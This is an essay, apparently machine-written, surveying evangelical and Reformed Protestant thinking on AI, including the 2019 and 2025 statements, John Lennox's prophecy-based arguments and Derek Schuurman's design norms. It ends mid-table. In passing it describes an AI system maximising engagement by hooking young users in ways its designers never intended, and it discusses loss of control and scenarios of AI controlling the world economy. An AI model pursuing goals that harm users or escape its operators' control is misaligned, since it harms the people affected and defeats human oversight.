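# Evangelical and Reformed Protestant Writing on the Promise and Danger of AI

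## The beliefs behind evangelical and Reformed views of AI

Evangelicals are Protestants who stress the authority of the Bible, personal conversion, Christ's death for sin and the duty to spread the faith. Reformed Protestants follow the tradition of the sixteenth-century reformer John Calvin, and the two groups overlap. Since about 2018, both have published books, magazine articles and joint declarations on artificial intelligence. Some writers treat AI as a gift to use, some as a temptation to resist, and some as a possible sign that history is nearing its end. In *AI Ethical Framework*, a briefing for the worldwide evangelical network Lausanne, McGrath (2025) describes opinions ranging from "idolatrous threat" to "divine tool". Most of the disagreement comes from a few older beliefs about human beings, sin and the end of the world.

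### Who evangelicals and Reformed Protestants are

The four marks in the definition of "evangelical" come from the historian David Bebbington, who was describing modern Britain. Treier and Shin (2022), in *Evangelical Theology*, treat his list as the standard one but point out that it would also fit St Francis of Assisi, unless one ties it to the British and American revivals of the 1730s in which the movement began. Evangelicals belong to many denominations, while the Reformed tradition has its own churches and written confessions. It began in Switzerland, spread early to the Netherlands and Scotland, and includes Presbyterians and the Dutch Reformed. Its theologians stress God's rule over every part of life, including science and technology.

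Many people are both evangelical and Reformed. *What is an Evangelical?*, from the American National Association of Evangelicals, lists Reformed, Pentecostal and Anabaptist Christians among the traditions the association brings together. Jonathan Edwards, the eighteenth-century revival preacher, was a staunch Calvinist. But some Reformed thinkers are not clearly evangelical. Herman Bavinck, a Dutch theologian who died in 1921, thought of himself as Dutch Reformed first, and Treier and Shin hesitate to count him as part of the evangelical movement.

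No one speaks for all evangelical and Reformed Protestants. The Vatican's January 2025 note on AI could stand as the Catholic position, but evangelicals have "no mechanisms of formal dogmatic discipline", in Treier and Shin's phrase, so a declaration carries as much weight as its signers lend it. Leaders can also sign statements with other groups. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that the president of the National Association of Evangelicals signed a joint Jewish and Christian text in Rome. Anyone can draft a declaration, too. In June 2026 a blogger complained, in Theologia et Vita's *What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?* (2026), that evangelicals had not made "much good theology" out of AI, and posted *Image and Artifact*, a draft declaration of twenty-four articles, for readers to correct. The draft represents no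 church, but it spells out doctrines that other writers take for granted.

Evangelicals also rank their doctrines. In a scheme that Treier and Shin report, the Trinity and the authority of scripture are first-level doctrines, and denying them puts a person outside the faith. Beliefs about the end times are third-level, which means members of one congregation can disagree about them and still worship together. Evangelicals have therefore largely agreed to tolerate disagreement about the belief that most affects whether someone finds AI in biblical prophecy.

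### The image of God

In Genesis 1 God makes human beings in his own image, and Christians conclude from this that people have a dignity no machine shares. Genesis does not define the image. In *Creating in Our Own Image*, Herzfeld (2002) sorted the proposed definitions into three groups: a capacity, usually reason; the office of governing the earth on God's behalf; and a relationship with God and with other people. Herzfeld found that people thinking about computers had divided into the same three groups.

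For many centuries most theologians located the image of God in reason. AI has made that view harder to defend. Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* lists recognising faces, summarising texts and playing chess among the abilities that people once credited to human reason alone and that programmers have since given to machines. Defenders of the capacity view can appeal to another ability, such as consciousness or free will, but must then hope that engineers never reproduce it. The view had a problem long before computers, because infants and people with dementia reason less well than healthy adults, yet evangelicals insist that they bear the image fully. *Image and Artifact* accordingly denies that the image "consists merely in intelligence, computation, or the use of language".

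The other two readings hold up better, but only if the office and the relationship depend on God's choice. A deputy who does all the mayor's work still isn't the mayor. If governing or conversing well were what counted, machines would be competitors here too, since a machine might manage a farm or a power grid better than any human steward, and a chatbot can keep up its end of a conversation. *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, an essay from the Theopolis Institute, makes this point against both technologists and Christian critics of AI. It calls their shared mistake "commensurability", the habit of putting humans and AI on one scale. Technologists do this when they predict that machines will overtake us, and Christian critics do it when they try desperately to prove that AI doesn't really understand.

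I think that argument succeeds. If human worth depends on God's choice alone, no machine's performance can threaten it. But for the same reason, we can't use the doctrine to predict what machines will be able to do or how dangerous they will be.

### Creation, fall and the tower

Reformed writers in particular judge technology by a story in four parts: creation, fall, redemption and new creation. In this story, God makes a good world and tells people to develop it, so a Christian cannot call programming evil in itself. Sin then distorts everything people do, which means that greed and deceit will affect how they design AI systems as well as how they use them. Christ opens the way to repair, which is a reason to try mending bad systems before abandoning them. At the end God completes the work himself, so no engineer can build the perfect world he has promised. Writers who forget the fall become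 too enthusiastic about technology, while forgetting creation leads them to want to withdraw from it. Those who forget the new creation tend to look to technology for salvation, an attitude that the computer scientist Derek Schuurman calls technicism.

Idolatry means giving a made thing the trust or worship that belongs to God. The usual biblical example is the golden calf of Exodus 32, which Jason Thacker, a Southern Baptist writer on technology, applied to AI at an event covered in Baptist Standard's *Evangelicals raise spiritual questions about artificial intelligence*. *Image and Artifact* instead uses Psalm 115, where the idols have mouths but cannot speak. Chatbots can speak, which makes the temptation stronger. On this account, the harm comes from people treating the machine as a god, though it never becomes one.

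The Tower of Babel is the standard image of technical pride. In Genesis 11, people who share one language start building a brick tower to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. *Image and Artifact* makes the comparison most sharply, in an article against transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome present human limits, including death. The article calls mind uploading and the merging of humans with machines "a tower of Babel raised in silicon".

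The comparison with Babel is a criticism of the builders' ambition rather than of the technology itself. It fits a plan to abolish death far better than it fits a translation program. It is of little help in cases between these, such as a laboratory that wants both to cure diseases and to make a name for itself, because Genesis 11 offers no way to weigh the two motives. The story also gives readers a reason not to panic, because God stops the builders without much trouble.

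### Three ways to read Revelation

Revelation, the last book of the Bible, is a series of visions. In chapter 13, a beast rises from the sea and gains authority over every nation. A second beast has people make an image of the first and gives the image breath so that it can speak. It also forces everyone to take a mark, and no one can buy or sell without it. Chapter 20 describes a reign of Christ that lasts a thousand years.

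Futurists read most of this as a prediction of events still to come, just before Christ returns. Preterists read most of it as a description of the first century, in which the beast is the Roman Empire or the emperor Nero, whose name in Hebrew letters can add up to 666. Amillennialists, who are common among the Reformed, read the thousand years in chapter 20 as a symbol of the present age of the church. That reading doesn't settle who the beast was, so a person can be both amillennial and preterist. Many amillennialists think the beast represents every power that has demanded worship, from Rome onwards, and some also expect a last and worst one.

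Futurists more readily see AI in Revelation 13 because they believe its prophecies are still unfulfilled. They expect someone to run a speaking image and police every purchase on earth, and AI joined to digital payments is the first technology that seems capable of this. John Lennox, the Oxford mathematician, connects AI with these prophecies. Preterists believe the Roman emperors fulfilled them long ago. An amillennial reader can say that a surveillance state behaves like the beast without supposing that the prophecy was about computers.

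Futurists have made such matches before, with barcodes, credit cards and implanted chips. A match shows that a tyrant could use the technology as the vision describes, but not that this tyrant is coming soon or that no later invention will fit the description better.

### The statements of 2019 and 2025

On 11 April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles". Thacker led the drafting. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), the first endorsers were about 65 evangelical leaders, including the Reformed theologian Michael Horton and the magazine's editor in chief. The statement has twelve articles, each pairing things the signers affirm with things they deny. Evangelicals knew this format from the 1978 Chicago Statement on Biblical Inerrancy.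 The blog Theologia et Vita explains that the format is attractive because it makes writers work out what each claim rules out.

The signers deny that anyone should assign technology "human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency". They accept AI as an aid to moral decisions but insist that only people will answer to God for the results. They call work part of God's plan and warn against using AI to move toward "lives of pure leisure", even if society grows rich enough to allow it. That warning applies to people who might choose not to work, but it offers little to a worker whose employer replaces them with a machine. *Image and Artifact* addresses that case, calling it unjust to discard people because a machine is cheaper.

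In the article on war, as quoted by Baptist Standard, the signers deny that "human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI". This keeps the blame on human beings, but it does not plainly forbid a weapon that selects its own targets, provided some commander remains answerable for it.

The signers concede that AI "often mimics or exceeds human ability" in processing data and reaching determinations. In their closing article, which Christianity Today quotes at length, they deny that AI will ever equal human beings in worth, or that anything people create can defeat God's plan of redemption. For this reason, they write, "we do not fear what is to come". No advance in capability can refute these denials, because neither is about capability. But they give less comfort than they seem to. Christians believe that God's plan also survived the Black Death, so a person could trust providence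 completely and still expect AI to do terrible damage.

Sympathetic readers found other gaps. David Brenner of the group AI and Faith thought the text was strong on theology but weaker on practical problems. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed a draft, called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the development of AI and wanted a more positive picture of what AI could do for society. In the four-part story, his first point concerns the fall and his second concerns the good that creation makes possible.

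The Swiss Evangelical Alliance backed a longer and more practical document in March 2025. According to Christianity Today's *Evangelical Report Says AI Needs Ethics*, the document runs to 78 pages and has seven contributors, including two theologians, several software and computing specialists, a business consultant and a trend forecaster. They rejected the idea that Christians should shut AI out, arguing that staying away would not reduce its risks.

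In a theological summary in *Gemeinde & Digitalisierung*, Wolf, Krebs and colleagues (2025) propose a "third way" between enthusiasm and gloom. They expect AI to do both great good and great harm, rather than a moderate amount of each, and people to feel both. The American signers use the image of God mainly to distinguish what belongs to humans, but the Swiss group also uses it to justify building AI. In their view, the ability to make AI reflects the mandate to rule creation, and writing code is a weaker form of Adam's naming of the animals. In their last thesis, they argue that Christians should not bury AI the way the fearful servant in the parable in Matthew 25 buried his master's money.

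The limits they set are mostly pastoral. They liken AI at best to an intern, who can take on certain tasks but should not be trusted blindly, and they warn that a preacher who uses it to save time may lose spiritual depth. But in one thesis, Wolf and colleagues state that AI will not be able to seize power on its own, because it still depends on human input and supervision, and that human misuse is the larger risk. This is a forecast about engineering, and the doctrines of the image of God and the fall do not support it. It rests on how much supervision AI systems needed in 2025, which is likely to change. Church guidance described in Evangelical Focus' *Artificial Intelligence is not just another resource* already encourages congregations to use "agentic" AI, software that carries out a task in several steps by itself, for jobs such as planning events and designing newsletters.

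### Using AI now and expecting things of it later

A church deciding how to use today's AI tools, such as whether to let software draft its newsletter, can answer much of the question from the belief that people are made in God's image, the commandment against false witness and the rule that a person stays responsible. Questions about what AI will become and whether it has a place in the last days require technical forecasts and, for anyone who brings in prophecy, a decision about how to read Revelation.

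Writers often move from one to the other. The American signers go from trust in God to calm about future technology, and the Swiss group puts its denial of an AI takeover in the same list as its advice on sermons. The move can also go the other way, as when a reader who identifies AI with the beast of Revelation 13 concludes that Christians should not use chatbots. None of these steps follows automatically. A pastor can use a translation program and still believe that a future tyrant will rule through later versions of it. The two conflict only if using the program helps to bring that future about, through the money it earns for its makers, the data it collects or the dependence it creates.

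## John Lennox: from "2084" to the Book of Revelation

John Lennox, an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford, became known among evangelicals for debating atheists such as Richard Dawkins and Peter Singer. In a February 2026 interview with the International Christian Medical and Dental Association (ICMDA) (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026), Lennox recalled that a conference of Christian leaders in London had asked him to give an opening talk on what Genesis teaches about human beings. The invitation made him curious about AI, and his reading led to *2084: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2020).

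Lennox does not claim to be an AI specialist. Costi's *How should Christians respond to Artificial Intelligence?* quotes Lennox's defence that a person can judge the ethics of using an autonomous weapon without knowing how to build one. This is fair for machines that already exist, but it works less well for Lennox's many forecasts.

Lennox's writing on AI has dealt with prophecy from the start. Montoya's summary of *2084* (2020) lists thirteen chapters, the last three of which deal with Christ's return, the Book of Revelation and the time of the end. Lennox updated the survey of technology in a much enlarged edition, *2084 and the AI Revolution* (2024). He followed it a year later with *God, AI and the End of History*, a 608-page exposition of all twenty-two chapters of Revelation.

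Lennox told the ICMDA that the title of *God, AI and the End of History* (2025) has misled people. The publishers were "very enamored with the bits on the technology" and wanted it on the cover, so readers took the book for his latest work on AI, which is the 2024 edition of *2084*. SPCK's page for the book still advertises "the terrifying prospect of an Artificial Super Intelligence". Frank Peters, who reviewed the book on Goodreads, had expected more about machines. He found little about them beyond Lennox's suggestions about how a world government might police people and that demonic armies might resemble swarms of drones. Peters missed a few references, since the pages on Revelation 13 that Muehlenberg quotes in *Lennox On AI and the End of All Things* also discuss deepfakes, chatbots and the worship of AI.

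### X-rays, faces and the knife

Lennox usually begins with narrow AI, by which he means a system built for one task that normally needs human intelligence. His standard example is a database of a million lung X-rays. Leading doctors have labelled each one with the disease it shows. Software compares a new patient's X-ray with these and names the most likely disease within seconds, often more accurately than the local hospital would.

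The technique that matches images of lungs to diseases can also match faces to names, so the police can use it to pick a terrorist out of a football crowd. The Chinese authorities can also use it to control the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang, and newer systems recognise people from behind by the way they walk. The example is well chosen because the pattern recognition is much the same in the hospital and in Xinjiang, so a Christian who welcomes medical AI and condemns surveillance AI is judging two uses of the same invention.

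The comparison Lennox makes most often is with a sharp knife, which a surgeon can use to save a life and a murderer can use to take one. He used it in 2020, when Christopher Reese interviewed him for Christianity Today, and concluded that people should learn to control technical advances and set them in an ethical framework rather than resist them. Klett reports in *AI could become a ‘very dangerous master’, warns John Lennox* that he used it again at the Sing! conference in September 2026.

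But unlike a knife, some AI systems now pursue goals. Lennox gave the ICMDA an example that doesn't fit his own comparison well. Someone tells a system to make money by feeding material to young people's phones, and it finds ways of hooking them that its designers never thought of, so harm can occur without anyone wanting it. Lennox seems to have noticed the difficulty. He said there is "a sense in which" the tool is neutral, and he was unwilling to separate the operators too sharply from their systems, though he insisted that only a moral being can take the blame. The knife comparison shows who is guilty but doesn't help when that person can no longer control the system.

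In 2020 he thought that case remote, telling Reese that a superintelligence controlling the world was "sci-fi stuff" and that the top thinkers in the field believed such outcomes were nowhere near. Many specialists agreed at the time, but advances in the technology have since made that view outdated. *2084* did raise the danger, however. Tripp Parker, the machine learning specialist who had found the 2019 American statement weak on sin, reviewed the book for AI and Faith and praised Lennox for quoting Stephen Hawking's warning that the real risk of AI is competence rather than malice. A very capable system could do great damage by achieving goals that differ from ours.

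By February 2026 Lennox was saying that AI systems showed agency "in a very restricted but real sense". He cited a newspaper article by a software developer who had described an app to an AI in plain English, left for some hours, and returned to find that it had written thousands of lines of code, tested the app by pressing its buttons, and improved what was inadequate. Lennox also cited Nobel prizewinners who fear that they cannot control these systems. He still called artificial general intelligence speculative and complained of hype, but he now described loss of control as a problem that had already begun. His theology was unchanged, though he thought it would be needed sooner than he had previously expected.

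Reviewers of the 2020 book wanted more on what the ethical framework should contain. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer admired Lennox's handling of secular worldviews but found little on specific moral problems such as work, privacy and weapons, which the book only mentions. The 2024 edition partly addresses this. In his review for the Center for Pastor Theologians, *2084 and the AI Revolution*, Nathan Barczi, a pastor with doctorates from Nottingham and MIT, lists the questions it raises about education, disinformation, scams, AI companions and simulations of dead relatives, though he notes that Lennox leaves out the energy AI consumes. Barczi calls the book an introductory guide, which seems right, since a hospital or school would still have to work out its own rules.

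### Harari's "Homo Deus" and the God-man

Lennox's main opponent is the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. Gollmer (2026), in *Review of John C. Lennox’s Book 2084 and the AI Revolution*, reads the enlarged edition primarily as a reply to him. According to Lennox, Harari's *Homo Deus* ("the man who is God") sets two tasks for this century, to solve death as a technical problem and to upgrade human beings into something like gods through drugs, genetic engineering and machines.

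Lennox approves of technology that repairs the body, including the glasses he wears, hearing aids, artificial limbs and drugs that correct chemical imbalances. He objects to attempts to improve on God's design, above all by changing the germ line, the genes that pass to every later generation. Here he follows C. S. Lewis, who feared that people designed by other people would be artefacts, and so less than human.

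The line between repair and redesign is clear for spectacles but much less clear for a germ-line change that removes a hereditary disease, because that change mends a defect and also alters all the patient's descendants. Lewis's fear is also a problem, because most Christians would say that a child born from an edited embryo bears the image of God as fully as any other child, and if so, that child cannot be subhuman. Lennox would do better to rest his case on Lewis's other worry, also reported by Costi, that power over nature tends to become the power of some people over others.

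Lennox's deeper reply to Harari is that a God-man already exists. In Genesis 3 the serpent promises Adam and Eve that they will be like God, and Lennox thinks transhumanists are repeating the offer. In the Christian story, God instead becomes human in Christ. ChinaSource's *A Guide to Hope and Wisdom in the Age of AI* (2025) describes this as a contrast between ascent and descent. In CBC's *Communicating Truth in an Age of AI and Deception* (2026), Lennox says he tells people who hope to defeat death by uploading their brains, "You're far too late", because God solved the problem when he raised Christ from the dead. Parker puts the charge most strongly, calling transhumanism an inversion of the Christian story and a "facile parody of it".

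The likeness between transhumanism and Christianity helps to explain why talk of uploading and superintelligence so often sounds religious, but it doesn't show which story is the original. Someone who doubts the resurrection could say that Christians and transhumanists both dislike dying and have both imagined a way out. The charge of parody therefore depends on the success of Lennox's argument, made elsewhere, that the historical evidence supports the resurrection. The charge also applies to rather few people, because many who use AI, such as hospitals that buy software for reading lung X-rays, aren't trying to turn humans into gods.

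Parker wanted Lennox to use the cultural mandate, the command in Genesis to fill the earth and govern it, and to say what AI is good for in God's purposes. He reasoned that if God made people to create, and if death is a result of sin, then fighting disease with AI looks like part of a Christian's work. ChinaSource's reviewer, James Hwang, does find some of this in the 2024 edition, where Lennox treats the ability to make such tools as a reflection of the creativity God gave people. Even so, Lennox writes far more about what people should not try to become than about what they should build.

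Barczi goes further, objecting that Lennox's argument is vulnerable if machines come to match people at handling information. Lennox never quite says that being human means having certain rational abilities, but he often criticises enthusiasts for claiming that AI handles information better than people do. Barczi wants an account of the soul and the image of God that does not depend on performance.

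In interviews Lennox usually points to consciousness. Mbah, in *Diary of a CEO's Steven Bartlett and John Lennox discuss AI*, quotes him as saying that machines "do not understand the redness of red". Consciousness is at least different from performance, since a machine might do everything a person does and feel nothing. But in *2084*, as Costi notes, Lennox wrote that human beings will never make a conscious machine. That claim is too strong if, as he told Reese, nobody knows what consciousness is.

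Lennox gave a better answer at the Sing! conference, where he said that human beings are special because they are "the only kind of creature that God could become". On that view, their dignity comes from God's choice and not from any ability. If Lennox had built his case on this, Barczi would have had much less to object to.

### From the man of lawlessness to the security bracelet

Lennox bases his argument about prophecy on Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, which he considers the key because, he says, it contains no symbolism. In chapter 2, Paul warns of a "man of lawlessness" who will sit in the temple and declare himself God, and whom Christ will destroy when he returns. Paul adds that the "mystery of lawlessness" is already at work, which Lennox takes to mean that Christians should watch their own culture for any tendency to treat human beings as gods. The Thessalonians could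 see this tendency in the worship of the Caesars, and Lennox thinks we can see it in *Homo Deus*.

He then identifies this man with the beast from the sea in Revelation 13, which he prefers to call a monster. Revelation is full of symbols, but Lennox learned from Lewis that a symbol stands for something real. He takes the speaking image and the mark to represent the rule of a world leader who demands worship and controls the whole economy.

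Lennox compares Revelation with a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), in which an AI comes to control the world's economy. In Lennox's retelling, the government gives every citizen a security bracelet that works like an Apple Watch. It records where people go and what they say, and on the government's command it can inject a lethal dose of toxin into anyone who breaks the rules. Lennox told the ICMDA that this was "exactly what Revelation is talking about", then immediately softened the claim, saying that it was a reasonable thing to say.

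In 2020 Lennox asked Reese why people who take such dystopias seriously don't go back to the Bible and compare. In his 2025 book he concludes that it is "odd and inconsistent" to take Tegmark and Harari seriously while treating Revelation as fantasy. He made the argument to a general audience in The Times that October. Evangelicals Now's *AI ‘scarily parallels Biblical prophecy’* (2025) reports that he told readers the biblical predictions "become more realistic by the day".

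### Does the comparison work?

People can take a scenario seriously without believing that it will happen. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from *Life 3.0*. In one, humans and superintelligent machines live together peacefully under a system of property rights. In another, people give up modern technology in the manner of the Amish. The twelve are not meant as forecasts, and they cannot all come true. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the book as asking readers what they want to happen, rather than what will happen, as if the future were already fixed. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin) makes a similar point about such exercises generally, that none can reliably predict the future of AI but they can widen the range of possibilities people consider.

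Anyone who takes Tegmark's bracelet seriously can't dismiss the mark of the beast on the ground that such control is unthinkable. That is a reason to consider Revelation 13 possible, but not to believe it as a prediction. Yet in a 2020 podcast, which Mind Matters' *Do Some Passages in the Book of Revelation Seem to Talk About AI?* excerpts, Lennox said he took the biblical scenario "much more seriously than Tegmark's". His extra confidence comes from his belief that God inspired the prophecy. He is open about this, and told the ICMDA that if prophecy is genuine prediction, and Christ has not yet returned, then it must apply at least partly to our own time. A Christian can reasonably hold that view, but Tegmark's scenario then only illustrates the prophecy and is no longer evidence for it.

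The likeness may also have an ordinary literary cause, since Western writers have borrowed from Revelation for centuries. According to Costi, Lennox groups the beast with Orwell's Big Brother, the World Controllers of *Brave New World*, the Head in Lewis's *That Hideous Strength*, and Prometheus, the AI in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. Lewis knew the Bible well, and one of Tegmark's twelve scenarios is called "1984". These connections make the resemblance less surprising, though they don't prove that the bracelet derives from the mark.

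Lennox's argument needs modern sources that are independent of the Bible, and he stresses that his are "completely non-Christian sources". But one of them is plainly not independent. Lennox described a conversation with the world-famous founder of a technology company, who agreed that AI is leading towards a totalitarian world state and that Scripture appears to describe something similar. By Lennox's own account, this man had a biblical background and had been talking about the Apocalypse, so his two opinions may well have influenced each other.

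Tyrannies also resemble one another. A ruler who wants complete obedience has to find and punish those who disobey, and controlling what they can buy is an obvious way to punish them. Some Roman emperors claimed to be gods in their own lifetimes, and Christians died for refusing to worship them. A first-century author who imagined that empire with no limits on its power could have written something very like Revelation 13 without knowing about computers. Lennox accepts most of this. He thinks the monster has appeared repeatedly in history, including in Rome, but that the final and worst one is still to come.

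The feature that best supports Lennox's argument is control over every purchase, which no Roman emperor could have enforced. He points to China's social credit system as evidence that a modern state could. As he describes it, people gain or lose points for their behaviour, and with them access to travel, restaurants and jobs. He told the ICMDA that this kind of control is "already operating", but conceded in the same answer that the system is complex and works only in certain parts. In the book he writes about what will follow "if and when" it becomes standardised and ubiquitous.

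The parallel is also incomplete, because neither social credit nor the bracelet involves worship as Lennox describes them. Barczi observes that worship is at the core of the Bible's apocalyptic writing, and in Revelation 13 the penalties fall on people who refuse to worship.

Lennox fills the gap with AI itself. He writes that some systems already seem to know everything, can be reached from anywhere and will advise on any subject, and that some people have begun to worship them. He predicts that "the world will end up worshipping an intelligent machine", but a few pages later he says that world control will rest with "a single human despot". The two statements are consistent if the despot is the beast and the machine is its speaking image. But in The Times he asked of Revelation 13, "Could this be a diabolical AI system?", which suggests that the machine might be the beast. In other passages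 AI is the means of enforcing the mark, which he has compared to a bracelet and an implanted chip. Because he considers so many roles for AI, it would be surprising if none of them fitted. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten takes this method further, setting out to match every symbol in Revelation with a person or institution in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI scene.

### How much depends on a futurist reading

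Lennox has said that Revelation concerns the first century, the future and patterns that recur through history, but his argument about AI depends on reading it as being about the future. Muehlenberg, who admires Lennox's book, says that it takes a futurist view and that readers with other views may object, as preterists and many amillennialists would.

Lennox's argument from 2 Thessalonians depends less on a futurist reading of Revelation. Plenty of Christians who don't read Revelation that way still expect a final great enemy of Christ, and they could accept Lennox's warning about making humans into gods. But the connection to AI depends on the mark, the speaking image and the control of trade, none of which Paul mentions. The passage is also less clear than Lennox suggests. The Romans destroyed the Jerusalem temple in AD 70, so anyone who expects the man of lawlessness in the future has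 to explain which temple he will sit in. Some Christians expect a new building, and others think Paul meant the church.

Scholarly reviews of the 2025 book by people who reject the futurist reading are hard to find. The closest is the Goodreads review by Peters, who writes as an ordinary reader and calls the book excellent. He says that Lennox sometimes passes over preterist interpretations and speaks "disdainfully" of amillennialism, while acknowledging that it was a main view in the church from Augustine's time. If that is accurate, it is a serious omission, because preterists and amillennialists are the readers who most need persuading that the comparison with AI is more than a coincidence.

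Lennox told Reese, however, that he was "very cautious" about linking AI to prophecy, and he said in the Mind Matters podcast that he was not one of the speculators who claim to know exactly what Revelation means. He ends his discussion of Revelation 13 by declining to be dogmatic about the technology involved. He told the ICMDA that we don't know who the number 666 refers to, and he blamed people who try "to pin everything down" for discrediting the whole book.

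Lennox is cautious about the identity of the tyrant and the choice of device, but he is quite sure about the outcome. He is also confident about small technical matters. *Communism, Tyranny and Our AI Future* (Muehlenberg, 2025) quotes him on implanted chips, which nobody can yet track from a distance, "but that will doubtless change".

Yet Lennox encourages Christians to act rather than wait. At the Sing! conference he rejected the division into "tech optimists and tech pessimists", praised the use of AI in Bible translation and urged serious believers to go into AI research. In his chapter on the beast he warns that some kind of social credit programme seems inevitable without sufficient safeguards, which implies that safeguards might still prevent it.

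## Derek Schuurman: technology as a calling with limits

Derek Schuurman teaches the kind of students Lennox would like to see in AI research. He is professor and chair of computer science at Calvin University in Grand Rapids, Michigan. He also directs its Center for Faith and Technology, according to Calvin University's *Derek C. Schuurman*. He worked for some years as an electrical engineer before earning a doctorate in robotics and computer vision, and he often writes for people who build technology.

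Derek Schuurman is easy to confuse with Egbert Schuurman, a Dutch engineer and philosopher, born in 1937, who sat in the Dutch Senate. Derek takes the word "technicism" from Egbert. *On Kuyper and Technology* quotes Egbert's definition, in which people act as "self-declared lords and masters" and use scientific control to bend reality to their will, solve every problem and guarantee growing prosperity. Derek usually shortens this to faith in technology as the rescuer of humanity. The short version fits a few enthusiasts, but Egbert's definition also fits a hospital manager who never thinks about salvation but assumes that more data and tighter control will solve every problem. *Technology and Christianity* (Bishop, 2025), a review of Egbert's collected essays, quotes Egbert's parody of the two great commandments: be as effective as technology allows, and as efficient as economics allows.

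### Silicon in the sand

Both men belong to a Dutch Reformed tradition that goes back to Abraham Kuyper (1837–1920), a theologian who founded a university and became prime minister of the Netherlands. Kuyper taught that Christ claims every "square inch" of human life, so an engineer serves or disobeys God at work as much as in church. He also taught common grace, the idea that God gives talent and knowledge to unbelievers for everyone's benefit. Derek Schuurman quotes Kuyper's remark that many pubs had electric light and heat while churches were still cold and dim. On this view, a Christian can gratefully use a language model that unbelievers built.

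The philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd (1894–1977) turned Kuyper's outlook into a system. He held that things have many aspects, among them the physical, social, economic, legal and moral, and that no single aspect explains the rest. A computer is a physical object, but it also costs money, changes how people deal with one another and can help someone treat others unfairly. Many aspects have norms that people can follow or break.

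Schuurman told the Calvin Institute of Christian Worship (2024) that creation includes everything God made possible, as well as birds and stars. Adam and Eve, he said, may have stood on sand containing silicon without knowing what people would one day make from it. He borrows the theologian Albert Wolters's distinction between structure and direction. The possibility of AI belongs to the structure of God's good creation, and people give it a direction, either in obedience to God or against him.

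Without norms, a Christian could use this doctrine to approve of anything, since nerve gas was also a possibility in creation. Schuurman agrees that being able to make something is no reason to make it, so his position depends on whether people can use his norms to decide what not to make.

### "Neither inevitable nor unstoppable"

Schuurman's *Artificial Intelligence* appeared in January 2018 as a discussion paper, with an invitation to other Christians to write articles in response. The journal *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* published a revised version in 2019.

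Schuurman calls technicism a form of idolatry. His most literal example is Way of the Future, a religious group that the former Google and Uber engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to promote a "Godhead" based on AI. He also discusses the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to upload their brains and live without mortal bodies. Psalm 115 teaches that people who make idols become like them, and Schuurman observes that people who want to upload their brains hope to literally become software.

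He opposes despair just as strongly, along with the technological determinism behind much of it, which is the belief that technology develops by its own force. He begins and ends with the film *Wall-E*, in which a spaceship's captain who can barely stand, because he is so unused to walking, wrestles the controls back from an automated system. He concludes that AI's future is "neither inevitable nor unstoppable".

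Following the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, Schuurman also recalls the sailor in Edgar Allan Poe's "A Descent into the Maelström", who survives a whirlpool by studying its currents. This story supports his argument less well, because the sailor never stops or steers the whirlpool. He escapes by tying himself to a barrel, and his brothers drown. The story suggests how one careful person might survive a technology that nobody controls, which is closer to determinism than Schuurman wants to be.

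Schuurman also thinks people should settle what humans and machines are before they ask what machines should do, because "we are often captivated by what things can do". He holds that humans bear God's image and machines don't, however well they talk. Starting there stops people from treating a fluent chatbot as a person, or themselves as slow computers. It is less helpful on safety, because the harm a machine can do depends on its abilities, and people can know that it is only a machine without knowing what it can do.

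### Built-in bias, six questions and the design norms

Schuurman insists that technology is never neutral, but he means two different things. Sometimes he follows the critic Neil Postman, who held that every tool has a built-in bias that leads its users to value some things over others. A streaming service that starts the next episode automatically, for example, makes it easier for any viewer to keep watching. At other times Schuurman means that people can direct a technology towards good or evil. His favourite example is gold, which the Israelites used for both the golden calf and the tabernacle. This is close to Lennox's example of the knife, and someone who believes that tools are neutral could accept it.

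Postman's idea is more useful for AI. In *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Schuurman cites research by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues on "latent persuasion", in which a language model nudges people by making some choices more convenient than others. If a model can do this, its designers have given it a direction before anyone uses it.

To uncover such biases, Schuurman adapts six questions from a talk that Postman gave at Calvin in 1998:

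1. What problem does AI solve?
2. Who has that problem?
3. What new problems will come with the solution?
4. Which people or institutions will AI harm?
5. How is AI changing the way we speak?
6. Who gains economic and political power through it?

He also uses design norms. In *Shaping a Digital World* (2013), he based eight norms on Dooyeweerd's aspects: historical, lingual, social, economic, aesthetic, juridical, ethical and faith. A review of the book in Christian Educators Journal illustrates them with everyday cases, such as whether an ordinary person can set up a remote control from the instructions. Calvin's engineering and computer science classes now discuss seven norms: cultural appropriateness, transparency, stewardship, aesthetics, justice, caring and trust. The social norm is no longer listed separately, which is a pity because chatbots have made it more important.

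### A chatbot for a pastor

In August 2024 Schuurman's denomination, the Christian Reformed Church in North America, asked its members to imagine a crisis in which their pastor is unavailable. Its *Seeking Shalom through AI* (2024) describes an AI pastor that could appear online immediately and listen for as long as necessary. Schuurman disliked the idea. His questions and norms are easy to apply to it, though he didn't go through them one by one.

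The problem is real, since one pastor cannot answer every call, but it is unclear whose problem the software solves. The caller wants help, the church may want to save a salary, and the company wants subscribers. New problems would include bad advice to someone in danger, confessions stored on a company's server, and church members who stop ringing each other because the app is quicker. The loneliest people would probably use it most and so have the most to lose. Words such as "pastor", "listen" and "care" would start to mean things that software does. The company could also influence what thousands of congregations believe, though none of them chose it as a teacher. Schuurman warns that AI output reflects the secular, materialistic worldviews in its sources.

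| Norm | Question for the chatbot pastor |
|---|---|
| Cultural appropriateness | Does it support the ways a church already cares for people, or displace them? |
| Transparency | Do users know that it is software, and who can read what they type? |
| Stewardship | Is it worth the money and electricity? |
| Aesthetics | Is it pleasant to use without a soothing voice that disguises what it is? |
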